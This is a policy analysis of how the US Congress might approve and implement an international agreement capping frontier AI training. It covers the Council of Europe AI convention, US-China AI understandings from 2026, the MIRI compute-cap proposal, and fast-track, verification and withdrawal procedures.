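Jackson had little chance of stopping the agreement, so he used the amendment to influence the next one. In *The Jackson Amendment* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), the arms control analyst Michael Krepon argues that Jackson chose wording that few senators could oppose and then became the judge of whether presidents had met it. In 1974 Jackson wrote to Nixon about the new talks. Nixon replied, in *Letter From President Nixon to Senator Henry Jackson*, that he had told his negotiators to give particular attention to the number of weapons on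 each side and to "throw weight," the payload a missile can carry. Nixon had reason to flatter a powerful senator, so the letter is only modest evidence of influence. President Jimmy Carter signed the resulting treaty in 1979, but Jackson judged that it fell far short of his standard, and it never took effect.

The Interim Agreement is the best precedent for approving a security agreement on AI by ordinary law, but it does not show that an unpopular agreement could be approved this way. Eighty-eight senators voted for the resolution, far more than two-thirds of those voting, so the agreement would very likely have passed as a treaty too. The resolution was also open to amendment. Jackson needed a simple majority to add his language, as he would have needed to add a condition to the Senate's consent to a treaty. His amendment asked only for something in a future negotiation, but the same majority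 could have delayed approval until the Soviet Union made a further concession, forcing the administration to reopen the talks or give up the agreement. Only a rule against amendments, like the one Congress adopted for trade two years later, would have prevented this.

### "Treaty" or "agreement"?

Campaigners for international limits on AI disagree about whether to call for a "treaty" or an "agreement." The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, asks for a "treaty." It had considered "agreement" for the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. One critic had heard that national security specialists think less of people who use "treaty" in this context.

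According to a participant in those discussions who does not work for MIRI, the institute asked people with more political experience for advice, and they said "agreement" would win support more easily but sounded easier to abandon. The participant said MIRI kept "treaty" because it wanted to state what it believes survival requires and leave compromises to others.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "treaty," which American constitutional law usually reserves for the Article II form. A campaigner who asks for a treaty may therefore seem to insist on 67 Senate votes without meaning to. The term "international agreement" can wrongly suggest that the president's signature would be enough, as another participant in the debate pointed out. "A binding agreement approved by Congress" would avoid both problems.

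The president probably could not ban private companies from training powerful models just by signing an international agreement, since a president acting alone generally cannot change domestic law. In 1953 a federal appeals court refused to enforce an executive agreement meant to keep foreign potatoes off the American market, according to the Congressional Research Service. The judges reasoned that regulating foreign commerce is not among the president's own powers. They also found that the executive had ignored a procedure set by statute, so their ruling may not have depended on the point about presidential power.

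Supporters of a stronger presidency can also cite a 1981 case in which the Supreme Court upheld an agreement with Iran that ended the hostage crisis and moved American companies' claims against Iran from American courts to an international tribunal. But the Court stressed that Congress had long accepted presidents' settling such claims. In 2008 the Court refused to let President George W. Bush order Texas, by memorandum, to carry out an International Court of Justice ruling, because that would have made the president a lawmaker. Congress has no comparable history of accepting presidential bans on AI training, and the affected companies would have strong reason to sue.

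The president could still carry out some parts of an AI agreement under existing statutes, for example by restricting exports of advanced chips. Stopping American companies from training certain models in the United States would require legal authority beyond those statutes.

### Which form lasts longer?

MIRI's advisers had some reason to associate treaties with permanence. In 2019 the legal scholar Julian Nyarko found that American treaties tended to outlast executive agreements. That does not prove that the treaty procedure makes agreements last longer. Presidents may choose it for commitments they expect to last, and an agreement that can win 67 senators probably has enough support to survive a change of government whatever its legal form.

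A later president can still withdraw from a treaty, however. Nixon sent the ABM Treaty to the Senate in 1972 because it was the more permanent of his two agreements. Only two senators voted against it, but it lapsed when George W. Bush withdrew in 2002, as the Congressional Research Service's *Next Steps in Nuclear Arms Control with Russia* records. Bush used the treaty's withdrawal clause without asking the Senate to vote.

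The Constitution does not specify who may end a treaty. When President Carter ended a defense treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued. In 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed, but no majority agreed on the reason. Four justices thought the case raised a political question that courts should not decide. Justice Lewis Powell disagreed but considered the case premature because Congress as a whole had not yet confronted the president. Since then, presidents have faced little risk that courts would block their withdrawal from treaties.

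Presidents often claim the power to withdraw from executive agreements on their own, including those that Congress approved. This claim is easier to dispute when an agreement concerns foreign trade, because the Constitution gives Congress power over that subject. Congress could raise the same objection if a president left an AI agreement that it had approved under its commerce power. It would have a better chance in court if it had forbidden withdrawal in advance than if it had stayed silent.

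Withdrawal would not by itself repeal an American statute. If Congress wrote a training limit into domestic law, companies would still have to obey it after the president withdrew the United States from the agreement, unless the law was drafted to lapse at that point. Other governments would lose the American promise but still get some of its practical benefit. This would be true whether the Senate alone or both houses had approved the agreement. However, an administration that wanted to withdraw might also enforce the law weakly.

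Congress can also try to restrict withdrawal directly. A 2023 defense law bars the president from withdrawing from NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Congress could put a similar clause in a law approving an AI agreement, but a president might argue that it intrudes on executive power over foreign affairs. Judging by the NAFTA and Taiwan cases, courts would probably be reluctant to settle the question.

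## Which AI agreements exist or are proposed, and what would legislators have to approve?

Only one binding treaty on AI is open for ratification, and it does not limit how powerful a model anyone may train. The United States and China reached several understandings on AI between September and November 2026, but they have published no agreed text that a legislature could approve. The most detailed proposal for limiting AI training, from researchers at MIRI, would require far more new domestic law than the treaty or the understandings.

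### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on September 5, 2024. The convention requires governments to make sure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024).

Suppose a city uses an AI system to screen applications for housing aid and turns down a family. If the system can significantly affect human rights, the family must be able to get enough information to contest the decision and to complain to an authority that will hear it. The government must also manage the risks of such systems for as long as they are in use, require testing before first use where appropriate, and give an independent body the power to check compliance.

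The convention requires much less of the companies that build frontier models. Each government chooses whether to apply the convention's duties to private companies or to take "other appropriate measures." Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The convention mostly exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, so a company could train a far more powerful model without being covered until the model was ready for use. The convention does not cover national defense, and governments need not apply it to work that protects their national security.

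The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence takes effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members. In October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified it, on May 15, 2026.

The EU's ratification counts towards the five the convention needs, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not itself a member. Its 27 countries are members, but they do not plan to ratify separately. Their governments decided that only the EU should join because EU law already covers the same ground, according to the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026). The three must therefore come from the other 19 members, 15 of which had signed. Even if enough of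 them ratified in December 2026, the convention would not take effect until April 2027.

Switzerland, one of the 15, signed in March 2025. Burkhalter reports in *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI* that the Swiss government planned only to have a draft bill ready for public consultation by the end of 2026. Parliament would consider the bill after that.

### How the European Parliament voted

In July 2025 EU governments asked the European Parliament to consent to the Council of Europe's AI convention, which members could not amend. Two committees backed the convention by 77 votes to 19, with 8 abstentions, in January 2026. The full Parliament approved it on March 11 by 455 to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The resolution's two operative sentences give consent and tell Parliament's president to inform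 the other institutions.

Members of the European Parliament noticed gaps in the convention. The two members who steered it through committee pointed out that it does not explicitly require human oversight of AI systems. The culture committee wanted creators to be able to refuse the use of their work to train AI. Neither group could add anything to the convention, so they put their views in the Parliament's *Recommendation on the draft Council decision* (2026) and still supported the convention.

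These members lost little by being unable to amend the convention. Three months before the EU signed it, Parliament had adopted the AI Act, a detailed EU law that requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Members could amend that law before adopting it, and the convention lets its parties go further than it requires. The EU will carry out the convention through the AI Act and other EU law, so Parliament did not have to pass an implementing law. The vote is therefore weak evidence of how Parliament would treat an agreement that forced European companies to stop doing something.

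National parliaments in the EU may still get a vote. The EU wants 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, the body that will oversee the convention. If it does not get them, EU governments want the European Commission to propose letting member states join as well, and many of those states would then need their own parliaments' approval.

The AI convention would be hard to strengthen later because an amendment takes effect only when every party accepts it. By contrast, the parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten some limits by a two-thirds vote. Instead of amending the convention, governments could negotiate a separate agreement on frontier models to supplement it, as its preamble allows, but legislatures would have to approve that agreement too.

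### What the United States and China agreed

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September 2026. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), they set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House gave no starting date for the channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House also did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share.

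The two governments published separate statements instead of a joint one, and used different names for the dialogue. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue," because Trump dislikes the word "artificial," and reported that the two leaders had agreed on the new term. China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue," according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The difference matters little for a series of talks, but in a binding agreement the definition of the technology would decide which models the rules covered.

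The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions." A drone that selects and destroys a single truck without human approval would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. VOA reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, so readers cannot check which version the presidents meant.

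Congress cannot approve an understanding that has no text, and neither the United States nor China is legally bound by one that their leaders only discussed. Congress could pass its own law requiring human involvement in American military decisions, but that law would apply to American forces whether or not China followed the same rule.

The incident channel needs much less from legislators. Officials can probably run it with existing staff and money, as they do other diplomatic contacts. It would work better, though, if the law required AI companies to report serious incidents quickly, because officials can only pass on what they know.

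Informal arrangements like these still have some value. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* thought the summit's working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. A crisis channel is useful to both sides even if they distrust each other, but a cap on training would require each side to give up something it wants, relying on the other's promise.

### A proposal to stop more powerful models

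Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a cap of this kind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe that AI substantially smarter than humans could cause human extinction. Their agreement would halt progress towards such systems until researchers learn to build them safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. People could keep using existing models.

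The proposal measures training by the number of calculations it uses, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP):

- Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and the authorities would monitor it.
- Training below 10²² FLOP would need neither.

The cap is well below the amount of training computation companies were already using in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times as many calculations as the cap allows to train its R1 model, and OpenAI used about five times as many for gpt-oss-120B, a freely downloadable model. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and setting the cap too high could be disastrous.

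The cap would stop the largest AI companies from training new flagship models, but the approval rules would also cover many start-ups and university laboratories. If a chip performs 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, about half the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, a thousand chips would reach the cap in less than 12 days. Renting them at $2.50 an hour each would cost about $700,000. A hundred chips would reach the lower threshold in 28 hours.

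The governments in the agreement would check compliance mainly by tracking chips. They would locate existing AI chips, bring them into monitored facilities and record new ones as factories made them. Intelligence agencies and police would search for hidden chips using sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Monitors would check whether the chips in the monitored facilities were training new models or only running existing ones.

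The agreement would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or that would make cheating harder to detect. Governments could impose sanctions on countries that refused to cooperate and "disrupt" dangerous projects if necessary.

An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement. Other powerful countries could join later, but Scher and colleagues want few governments to have a say in changes so that the rules can adapt quickly. They expect the cap on training compute to need revisiting because algorithms keep improving, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP in a few years will probably be much more capable than one trained with the same amount today.

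Scher and colleagues acknowledged that the agreement would have major drawbacks. It would sacrifice useful AI capabilities and the American lead in the technology, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors. They also accepted that it could create some openings for authoritarian power, though they thought the present course created more. They wrote that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist, and proposed introducing it in stages.

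### What would have to become law

Voting to approve this agreement would be only part of the legislature's work. The table lists the laws and powers that the main parts of the proposal would probably need in a country like the United States.

| Part of the proposal | What domestic law would need | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on the largest training runs | A prohibition covering companies and government laboratories, with fines and criminal penalties | Companies could split one run into several smaller ones |
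| Approval of medium-sized runs | An agency that can grant, refuse and revoke permission, and a way to appeal | Slow decisions could hold up harmless research |
| Chip tracking | A duty to register chips and report sales, and power to move chips to monitored sites | Owners could demand compensation |
| Inspections | A right of entry for domestic and foreign inspectors, with rules on warrants and trade secrets | Exemptions could defeat the purpose |
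| Limits on research | A ban on specified research, and protection for whistleblowers | Courts could find that it restricts free speech |
| Export controls and sanctions | Mostly existing powers | Future presidents could use them selectively |
| Administration | Staff and money each year, for the domestic agency and the international body | Later legislatures could cut the budget |

Members may also want to revisit the cap when they write the domestic ban. If the law set the limit at 10²⁵ FLOP and the agreement set it at 10²⁴, the United States would breach the agreement as soon as a company exceeded the lower limit.

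A fixed number in the statute would also mean that, if the Executive Council later lowered the cap, companies could legally keep training above the new limit until Congress changed the law. Congress could avoid the delay by directing an agency to follow the council's decisions, as it did for faster phase-outs under the Montreal Protocol. But members would then be voting for limits that they had not seen and that China would help set. The American government would at least have a seat on the council, while legislators in Japan or Brazil would be asked to accept its later limits even though their governments might have no vote.

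Legislators would probably be most tempted to add exemptions to the inspection rules, as they were in the law on chemical weapons. A national security exemption could do more damage in an AI agreement, because a government would be most likely to break the cap in military laboratories and the data centers of AI companies.

The limits on research would be the hardest part to defend in US courts. A ban on studying or publishing certain algorithms restricts what people may write, so researchers would almost certainly challenge it under the First Amendment. A training ban would be easier to defend because it regulates industrial activity, which Congress does routinely. Congress might therefore approve the cap without the research limits, which would put the country in breach of that part of the agreement.

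The EU could probably accept a cap on commercial training, but its 27 member states might also have to join an agreement that covered military laboratories. The AI Act excludes systems used only for national security, and each state is responsible for its own national security. Joining would involve their national parliaments, unlike the EU's ratification of the Council of Europe convention.

A treaty or statute can create an agency, but funding it takes a separate decision, which the U.S. Congress normally makes one year at a time. An AI agency would also have to compete with the companies it regulated to hire people who understand frontier models.

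### Who wants an agreement?

Trump has accepted talks with China but opposes rules that would slow American companies. In Shenzhen he said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. He called AI "almost completely good" but said that it had some bad elements and that "we have to watch it." After the September summit he told reporters that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes," and claimed that it led China by at least a year. A dialogue and an incident channel are compatible with these views, since neither would stop an American company from training a model.

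Bessent, who led the American preparations for the incident channel, similarly argues that American laboratories need to keep their lead because it is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. On this view, a shared cap would make the United States less safe even if both sides obeyed it, because it would freeze development while attackers kept using existing models. A counterargument is that better models also give attackers better tools, whichever country trains them first.

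China's public position sounds more favorable to cooperation. In September Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that in November he called on both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks. These remarks do not commit China to a cap, inspections or registering its chips. Trump has claimed that China shares his wish to leave AI "exactly where it is."

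A dispute over chips adds to the practical difficulties. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips in overseas data centers, and two Chinese ministries objected. The MIRI proposal would require China to disclose its chips to a system led partly by the US government, which is trying to limit China's supply of advanced chips.

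Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would instruct the government to pursue international agreements on AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and wrote in November that this could not wait until 2027. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Trump could veto any such bill, and Congress can do little to make a president negotiate.

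A pause in one country would be an effective safeguard only briefly. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. An agreement therefore has to include many countries to work for long, and each country that needs its legislature's approval adds a vote that could fail.

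Critics of a cap expect some governments to cheat, partly because the threshold is so low that a hidden cluster of 100 of the same chips could exceed it in less than four months. Supporters can answer that such a run would be much smaller than the largest ones companies already carry out. A run a hundred times larger would take 10,000 chips for the same period, and a site that large uses enough electricity to attract attention. That answer will weaken as algorithms improve, because smaller clusters that are easier to hide will be able to train dangerous models. Chip tracking also depends on the small number of companies that make advanced chips. China is trying to build its own supply, though Bessent thinks it is many years behind.

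Legislators would probably approve a cap only if they believed inspectors would catch serious cheating. The United States could not expect access to Chinese data centers without allowing similar access to its own, and Trump said in September that he was "not looking to open it up."

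## Could a fast-track procedure be written for a frontier-AI agreement?

Congress can set the rules for voting on an agreement before negotiators have a text, as it did for trade agreements in 1974. Nobody appears to have proposed this for frontier AI. Members of Congress have mostly tried to get talks started. In September 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues called on Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with China on guardrails for frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

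A bill that Representatives Sam Liccardo and Kevin Kiley proposed the same month comes closest to setting negotiating objectives. It would direct the State Department and other agencies to seek binding safeguards with China on model testing, independent audits, incident reporting and ways to verify compliance, according to IANS's *US bill seeks AI safety pact with China*. The administration would have to update Congress every month, but IANS mentions no special procedure for approving any resulting agreement.

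A fast track for a frontier-AI agreement would have to borrow from the trade laws. The ban on amendments would transfer easily, but the negotiating objectives, the consultation rules and the limit on what the implementing bill may contain would need rewriting.

### Objectives that Congress can check

Some laws that authorize agreements in advance set negotiating objectives (Congressional Research Service, 2023). For AI, Congress would want objectives on verification, the training limit and how the agreement ends.

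The 2015 trade act gives an up-or-down vote without amendment to any agreement that "makes progress" towards the act's objectives. That standard suits tariffs, because an agreement that removes half of a tariff is still worth having. It would work badly for a limit on AI training, because if inspectors could find only half of the large hidden training runs, a government that obeyed the limit could fall behind one that cheated. Congress would do better to make adequate verification a condition of the up-or-down vote.

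Legislators would then have to define "adequate." Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would tolerate, and neither came from a seismologist. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Daley expects a similar contest over limits on AI training, in which opponents present "killer amendments" as engineering requirements. A ban on amendments would keep opponents from adding these demands on the floor, but they could still write them into the objectives beforehand.

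A measurable standard in the fast-track law would help. Suppose the law required a 90 percent chance of detecting an undeclared training run of 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, would finish the run in less than 12 days, so a cheating government could have the model, and copies of it, before anyone noticed. Members could do this arithmetic before the talks began. With an objective such as "effective verification," they might not see the problem until the vote.

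Critics doubt that any standard would be good enough. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that an AI agreement constrains a party that honors it and gives an edge to one that cheats, and that permitted research looks the same as prohibited research. This is a good objection to limits on algorithms but a weaker one to limits on large training runs, which Daley considers reasonably visible. Congress could reserve the protected vote for limits that monitors can check, which would exclude the research restrictions that Scher and colleagues want.

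### Who would Congress consult through?

Two committees have handled trade agreements for decades, but AI has no equivalent. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft AI bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it would have gone to as many as eight House committees if filed whole. The representatives split it up instead. Eleven bills cleared the Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. An international agreement would also concern the members who oversee foreign affairs, the armed forces and intelligence.

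Section 151 works even when many committees share a bill the president has submitted, because every committee loses control of it after 45 days of session. Having many committees causes more difficulty in the mock markups, which happen before submission. If eight committees each held one on an AI bill, the president would receive eight sets of recommendations and could choose among them.

The 2015 act's advisory groups are a partial model for overseeing AI negotiations. According to the Congressional Research Service, each consists of the trade committee's chair and senior minority member, three more of its members, and the leaders of other committees whose subjects the talks affect. A similar group for AI could hold a single mock markup and decide whether a withdrawal resolution goes to the floor. Senator Wyden's tariff bill would create a ten-member joint committee to do comparable work.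 A new body would start without experienced staff or a reputation to protect, and existing committees would resist losing influence to it.

The executive branch has the same gap, since no official has the role in AI that the Trade Representative has in trade. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes fragmented responsibility in both the American and Chinese governments for evaluating models and negotiating over their risks. An AI fast-track law should name one official who sends the notices and answers to Congress. Otherwise, if members complained that nobody had consulted them, each agency could say the duty belonged to another.

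### Secrets in the agreement

An AI agreement would contain more information that governments want to keep secret than a trade agreement does. Daley explains that monitors checking whether a training run stayed below a limit might want to see how many chips a site has, how it connects them and what they are computing. Those details could reveal how fast a country can mobilize its computing power and which sites do national security work.

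Congress could require the president to publish every obligation, limit and exemption, and let a classified annex cover only inspection methods and the locations of sensitive sites. Daley suggests a similar division for tests of monitoring technology, protecting the methods but publishing the conclusions and uncertainties. Without such a rule, a government could put an important exemption in a confidential letter, a concern senators have already raised about the Saudi nuclear agreement. Members would also need technical staff with security clearances, because a legislator reading an annex on chip monitoring alone might not be able to judge it.

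### What the implementing bill could contain

Section 151 covers only trade, so Congress would have to pass a new statute to ban amendments to an AI bill. Passing that statute under ordinary rules would take 60 senators and the president's signature, and it would be useful only to a president who wanted an agreement. The new procedure could be faster than the one for trade. If an AI bill contained no tariffs or taxes, the Senate would not have to wait for the House, and both chambers could finish within 60 days of session instead of 90.

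Deciding what the president could put in the bill is harder. Congress wrote the "strictly necessary or appropriate" limit for trade bills, which usually change tariff rates, customs rules and some regulations. An AI bill would create crimes, set up or expand an agency, and give inspectors a right to enter private buildings.

Two competing American proposals show how members might disagree over the phrase. In November 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a bill that would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers, with civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. The bill would let states adopt stronger rules, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would instead override, for three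 years, state laws on how developers build models.

Suppose a president negotiated a training cap and added an override of stricter state laws to the implementing bill. Those laws would not breach the cap, so the override would not be necessary. The president could still call it "appropriate," arguing that companies would comply more readily with one national rule. Members who wanted the cap but opposed the override would have to vote for both or against both.

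Removing the words "or appropriate" would prevent this, but it could also keep out useful provisions, such as protection for whistleblowers, that the agreement did not mention. Congress could instead list in the fast-track law the kinds of provision that a bill may include:

- approval of the agreement and a ban on training above its limit
- registration of chips and a right of entry for inspectors
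- penalties, appeals and protection for whistleblowers
- powers for one agency to carry out these rules

Members could debate and amend this list under ordinary rules, before they knew which agreement it would be used for. Anything else, including the treatment of state laws, would go into a separate bill that they could amend. The essential powers would have to stay together in one bill, since the separate law for the Chemical Weapons Convention came 18 months late.

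The 2015 act also requires the president to submit a plan for enforcing the agreement, including staff and costs. Much of a trade plan concerns customs officers and border posts, while a plan for an AI agreement would let members of Congress see whether the agency could hire enough people who understand data centers.

### How long would it take?

The table applies the 2015 act's main notice periods to an imaginary agreement. It assumes that Congress has already passed an AI fast-track law, that the president gives notice of talks on March 3, 2027, and that governments settle the text in six months. The USMCA talks took about 15 months. The last column gives a shorter schedule that Congress could choose.

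| Stage | Time under the 2015 act's rules | Ends on | Shorter schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before talks | 90 days | June 1, 2027 | 30 days |
| Talks (assumed) | 183 days | December 1, 2027 | 183 days |
| Notice before signing | 90 days | February 29, 2028 | 60 days |
| Final text before the bill | 30 days | March 30, 2028 | 30 days |
| Votes in Congress | 90 days of session, at least 126 calendar days | August 3, 2028 | 30 days of session, at least 42 calendar days |
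| Total | 519 days | | 345 days |

Under the trade rules, the process takes 17 months even if Congress meets five days a week without a break. It could run past the 2028 election, and the bill would expire if Congress did not pass it by early January 2029.

Frontier AI can change a great deal in that time. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-2, and Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considered another increase of that size possible by 2030. Over the seven years after GPT-4's release in 2023, that would mean multiplying computation by about 3.7 each year. At that rate, the largest training run would grow about sixfold between the first notice and the last possible vote. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead over China at about seven months, less than half that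 period.

Congress would not necessarily be the slowest part. It received the USMCA bill on December 13, 2019, and the Senate passed it 34 days later, on January 16, 2020. At the same speed, Congress would approve the imaginary agreement on May 3, 2028, three months before the limit. But Congress passed USMCA quickly partly because House Democrats had spent much of the previous year bargaining over the text.

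The notice before talks is the easiest period to shorten, particularly if the governments are already holding a public dialogue. Shortening the notice before signing does more harm, because members and the public can use that time to find mistakes while negotiators can still correct them. The shorter schedule would keep the text public for the full 60 days that the 2015 act requires.

Technical work could delay an agreement longer than either chamber of Congress could. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas for monitoring nuclear explosions, and negotiators later used those ideas in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley argues that a similar group for AI would have to work in short cycles, which could begin before governments settle their positions.

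Governments could also restrain themselves while they wait, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972. An American president would need a statute to impose such restraint on companies. The fast-track law could let the president stop any training run above the signed limit until Congress votes or a fixed number of months passes. Companies would object to obeying a limit that Congress had not approved, but if the president lacked this power, they would have a strong reason to start their largest runs between signature and the vote.

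### Which later changes need a new vote

A training-computation threshold that Congress approves in 2028 could be too high or too low by 2030. Several governments planned extra scrutiny for systems above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Belfield says this threshold was meant to rise so that it covered only a few systems. Better algorithms could instead justify a lower threshold. Daley adds that training computation may become the wrong thing to measure, since models can gain new abilities by using more computation when they answer questions.

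The trade laws give little guidance on handling changes to an agreement. Under the 2015 act, according to the Congressional Research Service, substantial changes made after the act's deadline did not qualify for the protected vote. Wyden's Senate bill, as introduced, would instead require a joint resolution to extend, modify or end a tariff it covers. That would keep Congress in control but be cumbersome for a limit that needed frequent adjustment.

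The AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill on exports of advanced chips to China and other rivals, would give officials more discretion. According to *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam 2026), the bill's technical thresholds would stay fixed for at least 24 months after the administration submitted an AI strategy to Congress. After that, officials could change them if the relevant agencies agreed, Congress had been consulted and the change would not harm national security.

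The bill also includes a safeguard against attempts to get around its numerical limits. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to fall just below an earlier American limit, so the bill sets a lower limit for chips that companies first market after January 1, 2026. AI developers would have similar reasons to stop a training run just short of a cap and improve the model by other means.

An AI fast-track law could make the procedure for a later change depend on how the change affects people who relied on the original vote. Suppose Congress approved a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and allowed the agreement's council to lower it as far as 10²³. Members could work out in advance whom the lowest cap would affect. A hundred chips would reach it in less than 12 days for about $70,000, so it would affect many small companies. If members accepted that range, the council could change the cap within it after notifying Congress,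 much as the parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers.

Raising the cap would need another up-or-down vote, because it would remove the protection that members had approved. So would counting the computation that models use after training, because that would extend the agreement to companies that only run models. Technical definitions could change more easily. *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet* (Kushe and Mugdha, 2025) suggests putting terms such as "foundational model" in an annex that a joint committee of the parties can amend. That would work only if the committee could not use a new definition to widen the agreement. Redefining "training" to include everyday use of models could have more effect than lowering the cap.

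### Planning for the end

Finke examines how an agreement to limit AI should end, assuming that it caps training computation and that the NATO countries and China sign it. He distinguishes a relaxation condition, which raises the cap when the parties meet it, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement. None of the major treaties he surveyed specifies conditions under which its purpose has been achieved and the whole treaty lapses. Their provisions on ending mostly cover a country that wants to leave early.

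Governments could promise to lift the cap once AI was safe, but they do not agree on how to measure safety. Finke therefore recommends postponing the decision. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. The conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

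This plan would leave Congress several decisions. If the agreement took effect in late 2028, a Congress elected in November 2032, with many new members, would consider the proposed conditions. Members should vote on the conditions because they would determine when the cap rose. The original fast-track law would still have to apply to that vote.

If the two-year extension needed a new act of Congress, opponents could end the agreement by delaying the bill. Companies that expected this might stockpile chips and prepare large training runs to start when the agreement expired. Finke recognizes this weakness in any fixed time limit. Congress could remove the uncertainty by authorizing one extension in its original approval, but members would then give up a later chance to let the agreement lapse.

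Finke would also let a country withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events, such as a country outside the agreement buying enough chips to match the leading members. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond before the newcomer's site was ready. This notice period is shorter than most, though about 28 percent of the 86 agreements in a study he cites had shorter ones. The New START treaty required three months, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires twelve.

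A four-month notice period would give Congress little time to oppose a withdrawal. The trade procedure's 90 days of session take at least 126 calendar days, slightly longer than the notice period. A law that required congressional consent to withdrawal would need a faster vote, perhaps within 30 days of session. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement could realistically build frontier AI.

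### Four ways to approve an agreement

An up-or-down vote on a finished package is one of several designs that Congress could adopt.

| Design | Speed | Commitment to partners | Scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up-or-down approval | Vote within 60 to 90 days of session after the bill arrives | Strong, because approval and domestic law pass together | Influence before submission, then one vote on the package |
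| Disapproval window | About one to four months | Little for limits on companies, which need a statute | Agreement proceeds unless both houses stop it, usually over a veto |
| Treaty with conditions | No deadline | Strong on the text, but the domestic law can come late or differ | Two-thirds of senators must agree, and a majority can add conditions |
| Framework with delegated updates | Slow first vote, then quick changes | Strong while Congress leaves the framework alone | Full for the framework, limited for each update |

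The disapproval window is the design closest to current AI legislation. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42 to 2 in January 2026, would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress 30 days before licensing certain advanced chips for export to rival countries, or 60 days during the summer recess. Congress could block the sale by joint resolution. The bill would forbid the export of the most powerful chips outright.

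This copies the system for arms sales, in place since 1976. Khawam counts about 300 resolutions of disapproval, none of which has stopped a sale. He argues that the important oversight happens earlier, in a confidential review lasting 20 to 40 days. If the chair or senior minority member of a responsible committee objects, the State Department generally does not send the formal notice. These few legislators can therefore delay a sale that both houses would struggle to block. Other members have much less influence, and the arrangement rests on custom.

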